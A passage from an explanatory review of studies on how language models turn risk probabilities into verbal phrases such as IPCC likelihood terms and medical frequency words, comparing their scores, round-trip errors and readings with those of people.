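| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues summarise the models as consistent but miscalibrated, which fits R1 7B's likelihood phrases particularly well. The model repeated itself 96% of the time, but its ordering score of 0.18 is the score two phrases would get if they were unrelated to the risk. Other patterns could produce the same average, such as one phrase in half of the runs and two perfectly ordered phrases in the rest. Whatever the pattern, a patient would learn very little about her risk from this model's wording.

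Olmo 3 7B doesn't fit the summary. Its consistency of 0.45 is lower than it would get by tossing a coin between two phrases, but it used all seven likelihood phrases at least once. Its ordering score of 0.39 is no better than chance. The two Qwen models also used all seven phrases, but they chose phrases for higher likelihood as the risk rose.

GPT-5.4 had the clearest number-to-word mapping. According to the researchers, it gave each mode a single phrase and moved up the list in clean steps as the mode rose, although it saw only the draws. It probably did this without intermediate reasoning, because the experiment set a temperature for every answer and, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when its reasoning effort is "none". The instruction to reply only with the chosen words also kept the models from writing out calculations in their answers.

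The researchers tested whether GPT-5.4's lead came from their penalty. They replaced the logarithmic factor with (g/7)^β and varied β from 0 (no penalty) to 1. GPT-5.4 ranked highest at every setting, for both likelihood and uncertainty. The rankings in the middle of the table changed more. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 4B dropped as the penalty grew, because they used fewer phrases.

When the researchers replaced the IPCC's seven likelihood phrases with five from a review of medical terms, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.96 to 0.79. Qwen3 32B's score dropped by 0.11, to 0.67, but R1 7B's more than doubled, to 0.39. Part of GPT-5.4's success may therefore come from familiarity with the IPCC's list, which appears with its numerical ranges in many public documents. A hospital that wrote its own list couldn't assume that the model would order those phrases equally well.

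### How far the phrases miss

A model can rank risks perfectly and still overstate or understate them, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the models' likelihood phrases with published ranges, including the IPCC's. They took the midpoint of each range as the meaning of the phrase and measured its distance from the mode. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, and the other models by 24 to 41 points (the paper gives this range for "the other seven models", although there were eight). All nine tended to overstate the risk, GPT-5.4 by only one point.

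To show how well a model could have done, the table gives the average miss for three simple rules, each applied once to each of the ten modes. The calculation uses the midpoints of the ranges in *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018), which are 0.5%, 5%, 16.5%, 49.5%, 83%, 95% and 99.5%. The models' figures come from a slightly different set of ranges, so the comparison is approximate.

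| Rule or model | Average miss | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|
| always the phrase with the nearest midpoint | 6 points | 0.83 |
| all seven phrases, in order and as near as possible | 9 points | 1.00 |
| "about as likely as not" every time | 25 points | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 points | 0.96 |
| the other models | 24–41 points | 0.18–0.78 |

GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the list allows. The rest did about as badly as a model that always wrote "about as likely as not", and some did much worse. At least one of the two Qwen models must have missed by 24 points or more, even though it ordered the risks fairly well. A lender or doctor who saw only its ordering score would trust its wording too much.

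The ordering score also rewards some exaggeration. The nearest-midpoint rule uses only five phrases, because the modes run from 5% to 95% and the IPCC reserves "exceptionally unlikely" for risks of up to 1% and "virtually certain" for 99% or more. A model that follows the IPCC's definitions therefore can't score above 0.83. To score 1.00, it has to call some of the 5% risks "exceptionally unlikely" and some of the 95% risks "virtually certain".

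GPT-5.4's score of 0.96 is above the maximum for six phrases, so it must have used all seven in many of its runs. If it also gave each mode a single phrase, as the researchers describe, it called a 5% risk "exceptionally unlikely" in those runs. Its phrase for 15% could then be no higher than "very unlikely", one step below the IPCC's "unlikely". Health readers take "unlikely" to mean 18%, and Mosteller and Youtz's rule is that "very" halves the distance to the end of the scale, so "very unlikely" would mean 9% and understate the patient's risk by six percentage points. Exaggerating in both directions would barely affect the average error, because understated low risks cancel out overstated high ones.

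### Giving the models the answer

The models could have scored poorly because they had to estimate the centre and spread of 100 numbers before describing them. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with the correct mode and k in the prompt. This is also closer to ordinary use, in which a classifier sends a single score.

The extra information didn't improve any model's ordering or consistency. GPT-5.4's scores were identical, the Qwen models' hardly changed, and several of the smaller models did slightly worse. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the problem arises when models turn a known number into words. They suggest that models may have learned this from human writers, who also describe probabilities poorly.

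The conclusion is convincing for likelihood, because if a model is given the number 0.15 and still chooses a phrase unrelated to it, better statistics from the classifier won't help. However, supplying the numbers made most models' scores vary less between contexts, so an explicit number may reduce the influence of the topic even when it doesn't improve the choice of phrase.

The conclusion is weaker for uncertainty, because k has no familiar scale. Each prompt described a single prediction, so a model given "350" had no information that the experiment's values ran from 50 to 950. No well-known table defines how much evidence makes a prediction "highly certain", as the IPCC's does for "very likely". The models may have been unable to put k into words because they had no reference for what counts as a high value. Giving them a standard deviation or a range such as "8% to 28%" would test the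 wording step more fairly.

### Temperature and context

Raising the temperature made most models much less consistent and slightly improved their ordering scores, but GPT-5.4 remained stable on both measures. The researchers explain that a model at a higher temperature picks less probable phrases more often, so it is more likely to change its phrase when the risk changes, but also when nothing has changed.

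Part of the improvement may come from the scoring formula. A model that always answers "likely" scores 0. If a higher temperature makes it occasionally write "very likely" at random, its expected score rises to 0.18, although its wording is no more informative. Adding a third phrase at random raises it to 0.28. The small gain in ordering is therefore a poor reason to raise the temperature in a system that reports risks, especially because two patients with the same score, or one patient who asks twice, would get different descriptions more often.

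Context changed most models' scores, but in no common direction. The researchers grouped the six contexts by how much was at stake and by whether the event affected one person or many, and found no systematic effect of either. The weather professionals in Southeast Asia, by contrast, tended to choose higher likelihood levels for severe impacts. The comparison is rough because the models were scored on the order of their phrases, which would not change if a model moved all its cancer phrases up by one step.

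### Whether k measures uncertainty

No model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. The researchers report that all nine used only a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", whatever the value of k. This result depends on treating k as the measure of uncertainty, but the spread a reader sees in 100 draws depends on the mode as well as on k.

The two are easy to compare with the formulas in MathWorld's *Beta Distribution*. In the experiment's version of the curve, α + β equals k, so the variance is

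σ² = μ(1 − μ)/(k + 1),

where μ is the mean. For a mode of 50%, the mean is also 50%. The standard deviation is then √(0.25/51), or about 0.070, when k is 50, and √(0.25/951), or about 0.016, when k is 950. The draws in the vaguest case typically fall about seven points from the centre, compared with under two points in the firmest.

Away from the middle, μ(1 − μ) shrinks and the curve becomes narrower even if k stays the same.

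| Mode | k | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 3.5 points |
| 45% | 50 | 7.0 points |
| 45% | 150 | 4.0 points |
| 45% | 950 | 1.6 points |

A 5% risk with a k of 50 has a smaller spread than a 45% risk with a k of 150. A model that calls the 5% prediction more certain is right about the spread but loses credit, because the original scoring treats the prediction with the higher k as more certain.

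Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found the same problem when they scored the uncertainty answers again, using the variance of each curve in place of k.

| Model | Scored by k | Scored by variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Standard deviation, entropy (another measure of spread) and the width of the central interval gave almost the same results as variance. The researchers therefore claim only that no model passed 0.40 when scored by k. Another check, which used the means and variances of the 100 draws themselves, raised GPT-5.4's uncertainty score only to 0.39. That result is hard to reconcile with 0.57 unless the check converted the variances back into estimates of k.

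The size of the increases suggests how the models chose their phrases. Both columns use the same answers and vocabulary penalty, so the scores differ only because the share of correctly ordered pairs differs. That share can't exceed 1, so GPT-4.1 mini, whose score doubled, ordered at most half of its pairs correctly by k, which is no better than chance. If GPT-5.4 used four phrases throughout, its share was 0.52 by k and 0.80 by variance.

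A model could produce this pattern by mistakenly ignoring the spread of the draws and picking its uncertainty phrase according to how close the risk is to 50%. It would call risks of 5% and 95% "highly certain", risks of 15% and 85% "somewhat certain", and so on through four phrases, the last covering all risks from 35% to 65%. Its choices would have no relation to k, so it would score 0.36 by that measure. But curves near 50% are wider than curves near the ends, so it would score about 0.54 by variance, close to the results for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 32B. These models may therefore have used "uncertain" to describe whether the event will happen, when the task was to describe how firm the estimate was. The scores alone can't confirm this, but a tester could check by holding the mode at 45% and seeing whether the phrase changes with k.

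The moderate phrases are also easier to defend than the scores suggest. If every probability from 0% to 100% were equally plausible, k would be 2 and the standard deviation would be 29 points. No curve in the experiment has a standard deviation above about 7 points, so "completely uncertain" fits none of them, and a cautious writer might avoid "completely certain" too. A model that used only the other five phrases, in perfect order, could score at most 0.83. The researchers acknowledge that their penalty may lower the scores of models that deliberately avoid extreme language.

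Even so, the results for uncertainty are poor. By the more favourable measure, GPT-5.4 scores well below its 0.96 for likelihood, and five of the nine models score 0.40 or lower. With five uncertainty phrases to choose from instead of seven, no model scored above 0.24 by k. If a system asks one of these models how firm a risk estimate is, it will probably get a bland phrase that reveals little about the estimate.

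### Limits of the experiment

The models had to choose from a list, which made 60,000 answers per model easy to score but removed much of the difficulty of the real task. A chatbot writing to a patient can use any phrase, including "possible" and "may", which aren't on the scale. It can also add advice or reassurance. The researchers note that their design doesn't show whether a model puts a risk in context, mentions the alternative outcome or suggests a sensible next step. The forced choice could also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that might naturally write "about a one in seven chance" had to choose a vaguer phrase.

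No people took part in the experiment, and the researchers leave open whether GPT-5.4's mapping suits the public. The predictions were synthetic, with equal weight given to every level from 5% to 95%. Real risk scores tend to cluster at the low end in settings such as screening, where most patients are healthy. The experiment also included no risks of 1% or 0.1%, which matter a great deal for side effects. All the prompts were in English.

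GPT-5.4's success is hard to explain because it was the only large commercial model in the experiment, and it differs from the small open ones in size, training data, training methods and age. The Qwen results suggest that size isn't the whole explanation. The version with four billion parameters scored 0.70 for likelihood, close to the 0.78 of a version eight times as large and well above every other small model. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call for tests of more medium and large models before anyone concludes that the skill comes with size.

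## Translating numbers into words and back

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recorded which phrase each model chose for a risk, but they didn't ask the models to translate those phrases back into numbers. A model that writes "unlikely" for a 25% risk might translate "unlikely" back to about 25%, or it might give a very different number. Researchers can check by asking for translations in both directions, as Reagan and colleagues did with people.

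### What GPT-4 took 17 phrases to mean

Early language models barely connected probability phrases with numbers. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) gave models a short scene and two versions of a conclusion. One version used the phrase that best matched the probability people had given the conclusion, and the other used a phrase at least 40 points off. For example, after a scene in which a man takes a picture, the model had to prefer "It is certain that a man takes a picture" to "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". GPT-2 and RoBERTa, both small models of that period, preferred the right version 46% and 53% of the time, respectively. Guessing would give 50%, and two researchers who did the task got about 90%.

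*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three other models more directly. Most of these models were out of date by the time *npj Complexity* published the study in 2026. The study compared the models' answers with those from *Perception of Probability Words* (Fagen-Ulmschneider, 2019), an internet survey in which 123 people, mainly undergraduates, gave a percentage for each of 17 phrases. The models read sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and gave the probability that the launch would come first. In the main comparison, each phrase appeared in 15 short sentences.

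| Phrase | Median answer of people | Distance of GPT-4's median |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | 0 points |
| highly likely | 90% | 0 points |
| likely | 70% | 15 points |
| probable | 70% | 10 points |
| about even | 50% | 0 points |
| unlikely | 20% | 10 points |
| we doubt | 20% | 10 points |
| little chance | 10% | 10 points |

In a test that compares whole sets of answers, GPT-4's answers differed from people's on 12 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-3.5's on 11. The number is 13 in the published version, according to Ballon in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from the researchers' institute. Ballon adds that people take "likely" to mean about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths. GPT-4 probably also read "little chance" as higher than people did, since a median ten points below theirs would have been 0%.

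A statistically significant difference can still be small compared with the disagreement among people. The middle half of the survey's answers for "unlikely" ranged from 10% to 30%, so GPT-4's median was at the edge of that range whether it was above or below the survey's. For "likely", the middle half ranged only from 65% to 75%, and GPT-4 fell well outside it. A patient is therefore more likely to notice, or be misled by, GPT-4's unusual sense of "likely" than its sense of "unlikely".

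Some readings changed with the language of the prompt. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese, and GPT-3.5's by 65. The translation may explain this, because the common Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect". A hospital that translates an English list of phrases can't assume that the same numbers will apply.

Tang and colleagues also found that models gave less varied answers to sentences about "he" or "she" than to neutral ones, sometimes giving the same number every time. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) describes this as an effect of changing "he" to "she", but the preprint reports almost no difference between the two pronouns.

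### Choosing a phrase for a count

In a second test, GPT-4 received numbers and had to choose a phrase, a task closer to describing a classifier's score. Each prompt listed 20 measurements, such as heights, and asked how likely the next one was to fall in a given interval (for example, below 99). GPT-4 completed the sentence with "is almost certainly", "is likely to be", "is maybe", "is unlikely to be" or "is almost certainly not". Half of the prompts offered only the middle three. Three settings, two sets of measurements, 30 intervals and the two lists of phrases gave 360 prompts.

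The answer key based the correct phrase on the share of the 20 measurements that fell inside the interval. When GPT-4 had five phrases to choose from, the correct one was "almost certainly" for a share above 92%, "likely" for 61–92%, "maybe" for 41–61%, "unlikely" for 13–41% and "almost certainly not" for anything lower. For one list of heights, five of the intervals work out as follows.

| Interval | Heights inside | Correct phrase |
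|---|---|---|
| below 99 | 12 of 20 | maybe |
| below 96 | 8 of 20 | unlikely |
| below 93 | 6 of 20 | unlikely |
| below 89 | 2 of 20 | almost certainly not |
| below 80 | 2 of 20 | almost certainly not |

Tang and colleagues defined four scores, each the percentage of cases in which the model earns a point.

- Pair-wise consistency uses two intervals that between them cover the whole scale, such as below 99 and above 99. The model earns the point if it gives them complementary phrases, which are "almost certainly" with "almost certainly not", "likely" with "unlikely", or "maybe" twice. The order doesn't matter, so a model can earn the point with both phrases the wrong way round.
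- Monotonicity consistency uses a series of five intervals like those in the table. The model earns the point if its phrases never move in the wrong direction as the intervals change, and it may repeat a phrase.
- Empirical consistency checks each phrase against the answer key.
- Empirical monotonicity consistency uses two neighbouring intervals from a series. If the correct phrase becomes stronger, becomes weaker or stays the same, the model's phrase has to do likewise.

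A model that always answered "maybe" would get full marks for monotonicity on the five intervals in the table, because its answers would never move in the wrong direction. It would also get full marks for pair-wise consistency, because "maybe" is its own complement. But only one of its five answers would match the key. It would do somewhat better on empirical monotonicity, earning two points out of four, because the correct phrase stays the same in two of the four neighbouring pairs and changes in the other two.

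GPT-4 similarly scored almost perfectly on monotonicity, but it consistently repeated one phrase as the intervals widened. It scored much lower on empirical monotonicity, although it beat random choice on all four measures. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' vocabulary penalty guards against this kind of repetition.

The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, telling GPT-4 to compute the probability first and then choose a phrase. Only empirical consistency improved significantly, by 0.23 to 0.36 standard deviations depending on the setting. An accurate count helps most with that score, but it doesn't determine the phrase, because GPT-4 was never shown the key's cut-offs, under which 60% was "maybe" and 62% was "likely".

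The answer key is debatable for small samples. Two of the 20 heights are below 89, so the correct answer in the key is "almost certainly not". But a statistician who fitted a bell curve to the heights would estimate the chance of another one below 89 at about 20%, because several others are just above 89. The statistician's answer, "unlikely", would be marked wrong. GPT-4's scores therefore reflect how it estimates probabilities as well as how it words them, whereas a language model that is given a risk score does not have to estimate the probability.

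The researchers used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-5.4 later put simulated scores in almost perfect order, so GPT-4's tendency to repeat one phrase is probably weak evidence about the best current models.

### GPT-4 as one reader among many

People disagree about probability phrases too, so a fairer test of GPT-4 is whether it differs from people more than they differ from one another. Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (*A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, 2024) asked 50 people from a New York University participant pool about 23 phrases. Half imagined a doctor describing the chance of a headache as a side effect, and half imagined a financial consultant describing the chance that investments would rise. For each phrase, participants chose the probability they thought the speaker meant, in steps of 5%. GPT-4 did the same for both contexts.

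The researchers treated each person's 23 answers as a list and measured how far it was from everyone else's. With pᵢ for the list of person i, that person's discordance is

Dᵢ = Σ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖, added up over every other person j,

where ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. They calculated GPT-4's discordance with the 25 people in each group and scaled it down slightly, because each person had only 24 others to compare with. In both contexts GPT-4 had a lower discordance than the median person.

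Agreeing with people better than most of them agree with each other is a real but modest achievement for a model, because anyone near the middle of a group will do the same. If three people read "unlikely" as 5%, 20% and 35%, a model that answers 20% is at most 15 points from each of them, while the first and third people are 30 points apart.

A closer look at individual phrases showed a consistent pattern. Maloney and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict people's median answer from GPT-4's answer. In the medical context the line was

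people's answer = 11.35 + 0.825 × GPT-4's answer.

People would put a phrase at about 20% if GPT-4 put it at 10%, and at about 86% if GPT-4 put it at 90%. People's answers covered a narrower range than GPT-4's. In the investment context, the line relating people's estimates to GPT-4's had nearly the same slope but started close to zero, so the estimates matched at 10%, and people were at about 77% where GPT-4 was at 90%.

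These lines leave out one extreme answer in each context. GPT-4 put "low risk" at 85% for investments that might rise, explaining that a low-risk investment would probably do well, but at 10% in the medical context. It put "not certain" at 95% for the headache and 50% for the investments. The 95% did not recur when the researchers reran the medical questions four times. A patient who got that answer would be badly misled, even though GPT-4 agreed well with people overall.

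### Nineteen models and an upward shift

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, extended the comparison to much newer models. They tested 19, from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, on 11 phrases ranging from "impossible" to "certain". The prompt gave the phrase without a surrounding sentence and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times at its provider's default temperature. In early trials, some models treated higher numbers as less likely, so the final prompt explained what 0, 50 and 100 meant.

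The models' average readings put the phrases in the same order as Mosteller and Youtz's human averages. The two sets of averages were almost identical for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but the models' averages were higher for most other phrases. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also differed most from one another on this word.

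Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, also report that models tend to attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do. They used a different task, estimating what a phrase means for a model from how often its answers containing that phrase were correct. Their result is therefore about a model's confidence in its own answers rather than a score it was given.

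A calculation that Petridis and colleagues made for another purpose shows how large the upward shift is for the ordinary phrases. They added the average readings of two opposite phrases and subtracted 100, so readings of 20% for "unlikely" and 80% for "likely" give 0. The human results are negative because people read negative phrases as further from 50% than positive ones. The models' results are closer to 0. The difference between the human and model results is the combined shift of both phrases, so half of it is the average shift per phrase.

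| Pair | People | Models | Average shift per phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible, certain | −2 | −0.1 | +1.0 points |
| very unlikely, very likely | −7 | −4.3 | +1.4 points |
| improbable, probable | −16 | −8.8 | +3.6 points |
| unlikely, likely | −15 | −4.3 | +5.4 points |

The models' vocabulary is thus more symmetrical than people's, much like an official scale. The shift appeared to be about two points larger for negative phrases than for positive ones, but the difference was borderline significant, and it wasn't significant when the models also explained their answers. Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive.

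The apparent size of the shift also depends on which people the models are compared with. In the pooled health studies, "unlikely" corresponds to 18% and "likely" to 72%, which add up to ten points less than 100. Against those figures, the average shift for the two phrases would be about three points instead of five. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that Mosteller and Youtz's averages are old and that usage may have changed since.

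The evidence is more consistent for positive phrases than for negative ones. GPT-4 assigned "likely" a higher probability than the survey respondents did, and Maloney and colleagues' lines show it also assigning higher probabilities than people to high-probability phrases in both contexts. For low-probability phrases in the medical context, their line shows GPT-4 assigning lower probabilities than people, but Petridis and colleagues found the opposite for "unlikely". The studies used different models and different people, and nobody has repeated the medical comparison with the newer models.

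Asking for a short explanation made most models' answers more consistent but no closer to people's, and it increased disagreement between models. It also led to some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 in the test, once put "impossible" at 90% after reversing the scale. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave "almost certain" 1% because it estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing. For "possible", several of the strongest models became less consistent when asked for an explanation. The researchers think explaining may bring out the different meanings that people also give the word.

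### From a number to a phrase and back

Petridis and colleagues tested how consistently models convert numbers to words and back. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked it to describe that probability with any word or short phrase. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what number it represented. The round-trip error is |x − x̂|, where x is the starting number and x̂ is the number the model returns. For example, a model that calls 15% "unlikely" and then reads "unlikely" as 20% has an error of five points. The researchers drew 30 starting numbers for each model and ran each one five times, for a total of 150 round trips per model.

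The average error means little without something to compare it with. Imagine a model that ignores the starting number and always comes back with the same value c. If the starting numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 100, its average error is

(1/100) ∫₀¹⁰⁰ |x − c| dx = [c² + (100 − c)²] / 200.

If a model gives the same answer, c, for every starting number, its average error is smallest when c is 50, where it equals (2,500 + 2,500)/200 = 25. A model with an average error above 25 therefore does worse than one that always answers "even chance". Petridis and colleagues rejected a more lenient baseline of 33.3, the average distance between two random numbers, because a model could beat it without using the starting number.

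At the other end, a model with a limited vocabulary can't reach an error of zero. Suppose that only k different numbers ever come back. The best it can do is to divide the scale into k equal bands and return the midpoint of the band that contains the starting number. Each band is 100/k wide, so the starting number is anywhere from 0 to 50/k away from the midpoint, and the average distance is half of that:

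floor = 25/k.

When k = 1, the answer is always 50, as before, and the floor is 25. GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, so its floor is 25/15, or 1.67. Its error was 4.49, which is 2.82 points above the floor.

Some of that excess may come from the uneven spacing of the values. If a model's phrases translate back to 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95, and it always picks the phrase with the nearest value, its average error is 5.9, compared with a floor of 5. The model is perfectly consistent, but its values are too close together at the ends of the scale and too far apart in the middle.

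The table gives the results for nine of the 19 models.

| Model | Different values returned | Floor | Average error | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | 2.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.78 | 5.02 | 2.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 6.63 | 4.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 | 13.23 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | 19.44 |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 | 23.19 |
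| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 | 24.27 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | 23.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 | 25.63 |

The last four models did worse than always answering 50. They may still have used the starting number, since a model that gives extreme answers makes large errors when it is wrong. Reversing the scale produces especially large errors. If 10 comes back as 90, the error is 80 points, and a model that reversed every number would have an average error of 50 points.

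To test whether each model's starting and returned numbers were connected, the researchers shuffled them 5,000 times and counted how often a random pairing showed at least as strong a connection as the real one. This almost never happened for GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen 14B, so their returned numbers retained some information about the starting numbers. For Mistral 7B it happened in about 10% of the shuffles, which is too often to rule out chance. Llama 3 8B was borderline.

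The researchers also counted the different phrases a model gave for the same number. GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase nearly every time. It was also perfectly consistent in Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' experiment, where it picked from a supplied list of the IPCC's terms. Here it used its own vocabulary, so its consistency doesn't depend on having those terms in the prompt. Gemma 4 8B used about three different phrases in five attempts, but it still beat the constant answer because it often converted those phrases back into similar numbers.

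Comparing versions from the same family gives a clearer idea of how much size matters:

| Family | Larger version | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 26B: 7.61 | 8B: 20.69 |
| GPT-4o | full: 7.05 | mini: 12.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | full: 5.02 | nano: 26.77 |
| Claude 4.5 | Opus: 6.63 | Haiku: 15.02 |

The larger version had the smaller error in each pair. The pattern isn't perfect, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the middle model of its family, had an error of 6.02, slightly lower than that of Opus. Versions in the same family can also differ in training, and Petridis and colleagues want more versions tested before they firmly attribute the difference to size.

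### Why a high reading gives the patient a low estimate

If a model maps "unlikely" to a higher probability than people do, patients who read the word will underestimate their risk. Suppose a patient's risk score is 24% and the model maps "unlikely" to 24%, so it writes "unlikely". The patient takes the word to mean 18%, the average in the health studies, and underestimates her risk by six percentage points. If doctors treat the disease from a risk of 20%, she wrongly believes that she is below the treatment threshold.

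The same happens with positive phrases. Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while the reader takes it to mean about 65%. Whether the reader is too hopeful or too worried depends on the event. Petridis and colleagues point out that "side effects are unlikely" would give false reassurance, while "recovery is unlikely" would make the prospects look worse than the model estimated.

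The round trip can't detect this error. In the example, the model turns 24% into "unlikely" and "unlikely" back into 24%, so its round-trip error is zero. If h is the model's own reading of a phrase and, as before, f is its rule for choosing one and g the patient's reading, the patient's error splits into two parts:

g(f(p)) − p = [g(f(p)) − h(f(p))] + [h(f(p)) − p].

The round trip measures the size of the second bracket but not its sign. The first bracket is the difference between the patient's and the model's readings of the phrase, which is −6 points in the example. A model could write "likely" for 15% and "unlikely" for 85%, read the words back as 15% and 85%, and have a round-trip error of zero while misleading readers. The real models don't do this, since their readings follow the human order, but a small round-trip error alone wouldn't show that.

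The formula also limits what a tester can conclude from the upward shift. For GPT-5.5, the second bracketed term is usually small, so a tester can predict fairly well when the model will write a phrase from how it reads that phrase. For Llama 3 8B, the term is so large that the model's reading of "unlikely" is of very little use in predicting which risks it will call unlikely, and the patient could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

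Petridis and colleagues didn't ask any readers what they believed after seeing a model's phrase, so the underestimate is a prediction from averages. It also seems to conflict with Cerda-Mardini and colleagues' finding that all nine of their models tended to overstate the risk. This may be partly because Cerda-Mardini and colleagues compared the phrases with official ranges instead of people's readings. The midpoint of the IPCC's range for "likely" is 83%, but people in the health studies put the word at 72%. If a model writes "likely" for a risk of 75%, it overstates the risk by eight points on the IPCC's scale but understates it by three points for those readers.

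## Medical terms, severity and the model's own beliefs

A patient with a 15% risk should get the same description whether she asks calmly or in a panic, and whether or not the language model agrees with the classifier. Two studies tested influences like these. One varied how serious and how anxious a medical question was, and the other varied whether the models believed a statement. Both asked models to interpret phrases rather than choose them, so the results only suggest what might affect a model's choice of words.

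### Ten medical terms

Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what ten probability terms meant. The questions imitated those of patients. Some concerned a severe condition and others a mild one, and some sounded anxious. The chatbots could answer freely in one experiment and were told to give a single probability in the other.

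The table shows eight of the ten terms. The chatbots' figures come from calm questions about mild conditions, and lay people's interpretations come from the health review.

| Term | Lay people | Chatbots' average | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| rare | 10.0% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| uncommon | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| unlikely | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.0%, 20.5% |
| possible | 43.3% | 30.0% | 13.8%, 55.5% |
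| common | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| likely | 71.9% | 69.1% | 66.8%, 74.2% |
| usual | 75.4% | 42.0% | 15.1%, 52.5% |
| very likely | 84.3% | 82.2% | 77.0%, 90.0% |

The chatbots came within three percentage points of people on "unlikely", "probable", "likely" and "very likely". They differed much more from people, and from one another, on "common" and "usual", which describe how often something happens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put "uncommon" at 15.0%, "usual" at 15.1% and "common" at 16.5%, while patients take these words to mean roughly 18%, 75% and 59%. If the model chose words according to its own readings, all three would suit a 15% risk about equally well.

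The average of these four chatbots was lower than people's for eight of the ten terms, which complicates the upward shift that Petridis and colleagues found in 19 newer models. For "possible", models were 14 points above people in one study and 13 points below in the other. The models, the human averages and the setting all differ, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible. A correction based on phrases without context could easily make medical wording worse.

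### Calling a 5% side effect "common"

On the European drug-label scale, "common" covers risks from 1% to 10%, so it is the correct word for a side effect that 5% of patients get. The next table shows how far off a patient's estimate of the risk would be under each reading of the word.

| Source of the reading | Meaning of "common" | Error for a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.5% | +11.5 points |
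| Grok 2.0 | 24.5% | +19.5 points |
| average of the four chatbots | 36.2% | +31.2 points |
| ChatGPT-4o | 38.5% | +33.5 points |
| lay people | 58.7% | +53.7 points |
| Gemini 2.0 | 65.5% | +60.5 points |

Out of 1,000 people who take the medicine, 50 would get the side effect, but a typical lay reader would expect 587 to get it. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reports that average estimates for the word ranged from 34% to 71% across studies, and individual answers from 10% to 100%.

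Jackson and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were closer to lay readings than to the official definitions, and may therefore amplify patients' misunderstandings. Vanderbilt Health, where two of the researchers work, repeats this claim in its news report. But the averages suggest that the chatbots would reduce these misunderstandings without correcting them. A patient who takes "common" to mean 59% and then hears 36% from a chatbot would still greatly overestimate the risk, but by less than before. The same is true of "uncommon" and "rare". For "common", Claude and Grok were nearer to the top of the official range than to the lay average, and only Gemini would have increased a typical patient's error. The main danger may be to patients who would otherwise have looked up the official range.

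The chatbots' readings also conflict with the label scale when a model uses them to choose a word for a number. For a 5% risk, the closest of the ten terms was "rare", which the chatbots read as 4.2% on average. Lay people read "rare" as 10%, so a patient would overestimate the risk by only five percentage points. But the same word wouldn't suit a pharmacist who knew the label scale, which reserves "rare" for risks of up to 0.1%. The pharmacist would think the side effect at least 50 times less frequent than it is.

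A language model that has the classifier's 5% in its prompt can avoid all of this by giving the patient the number. It has to guess when an earlier step has already replaced the number with a word such as "common", as a drug leaflet does.

### Severe conditions and anxious patients

When the chatbots could answer freely, they often explained a term without giving a number, which Jackson and colleagues call abstention. Claude did this on 30.9% of 800 prompts, Grok on 76.1%, Gemini on 93.0% and ChatGPT on 93.5%.

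The paper reports separate rates for severe conditions and anxious questions. The table also gives rates for mild conditions and calm questions, calculated on the assumption that half of the prompts were of each kind. This assumption fits the reported margins of error.

| Chatbot | Mild | Severe | Calm | Anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 89% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 91% | 95% | 92% | 94% |
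| Grok 2.0 | 66% | 87% | 61% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 39% | 19% | 43% |

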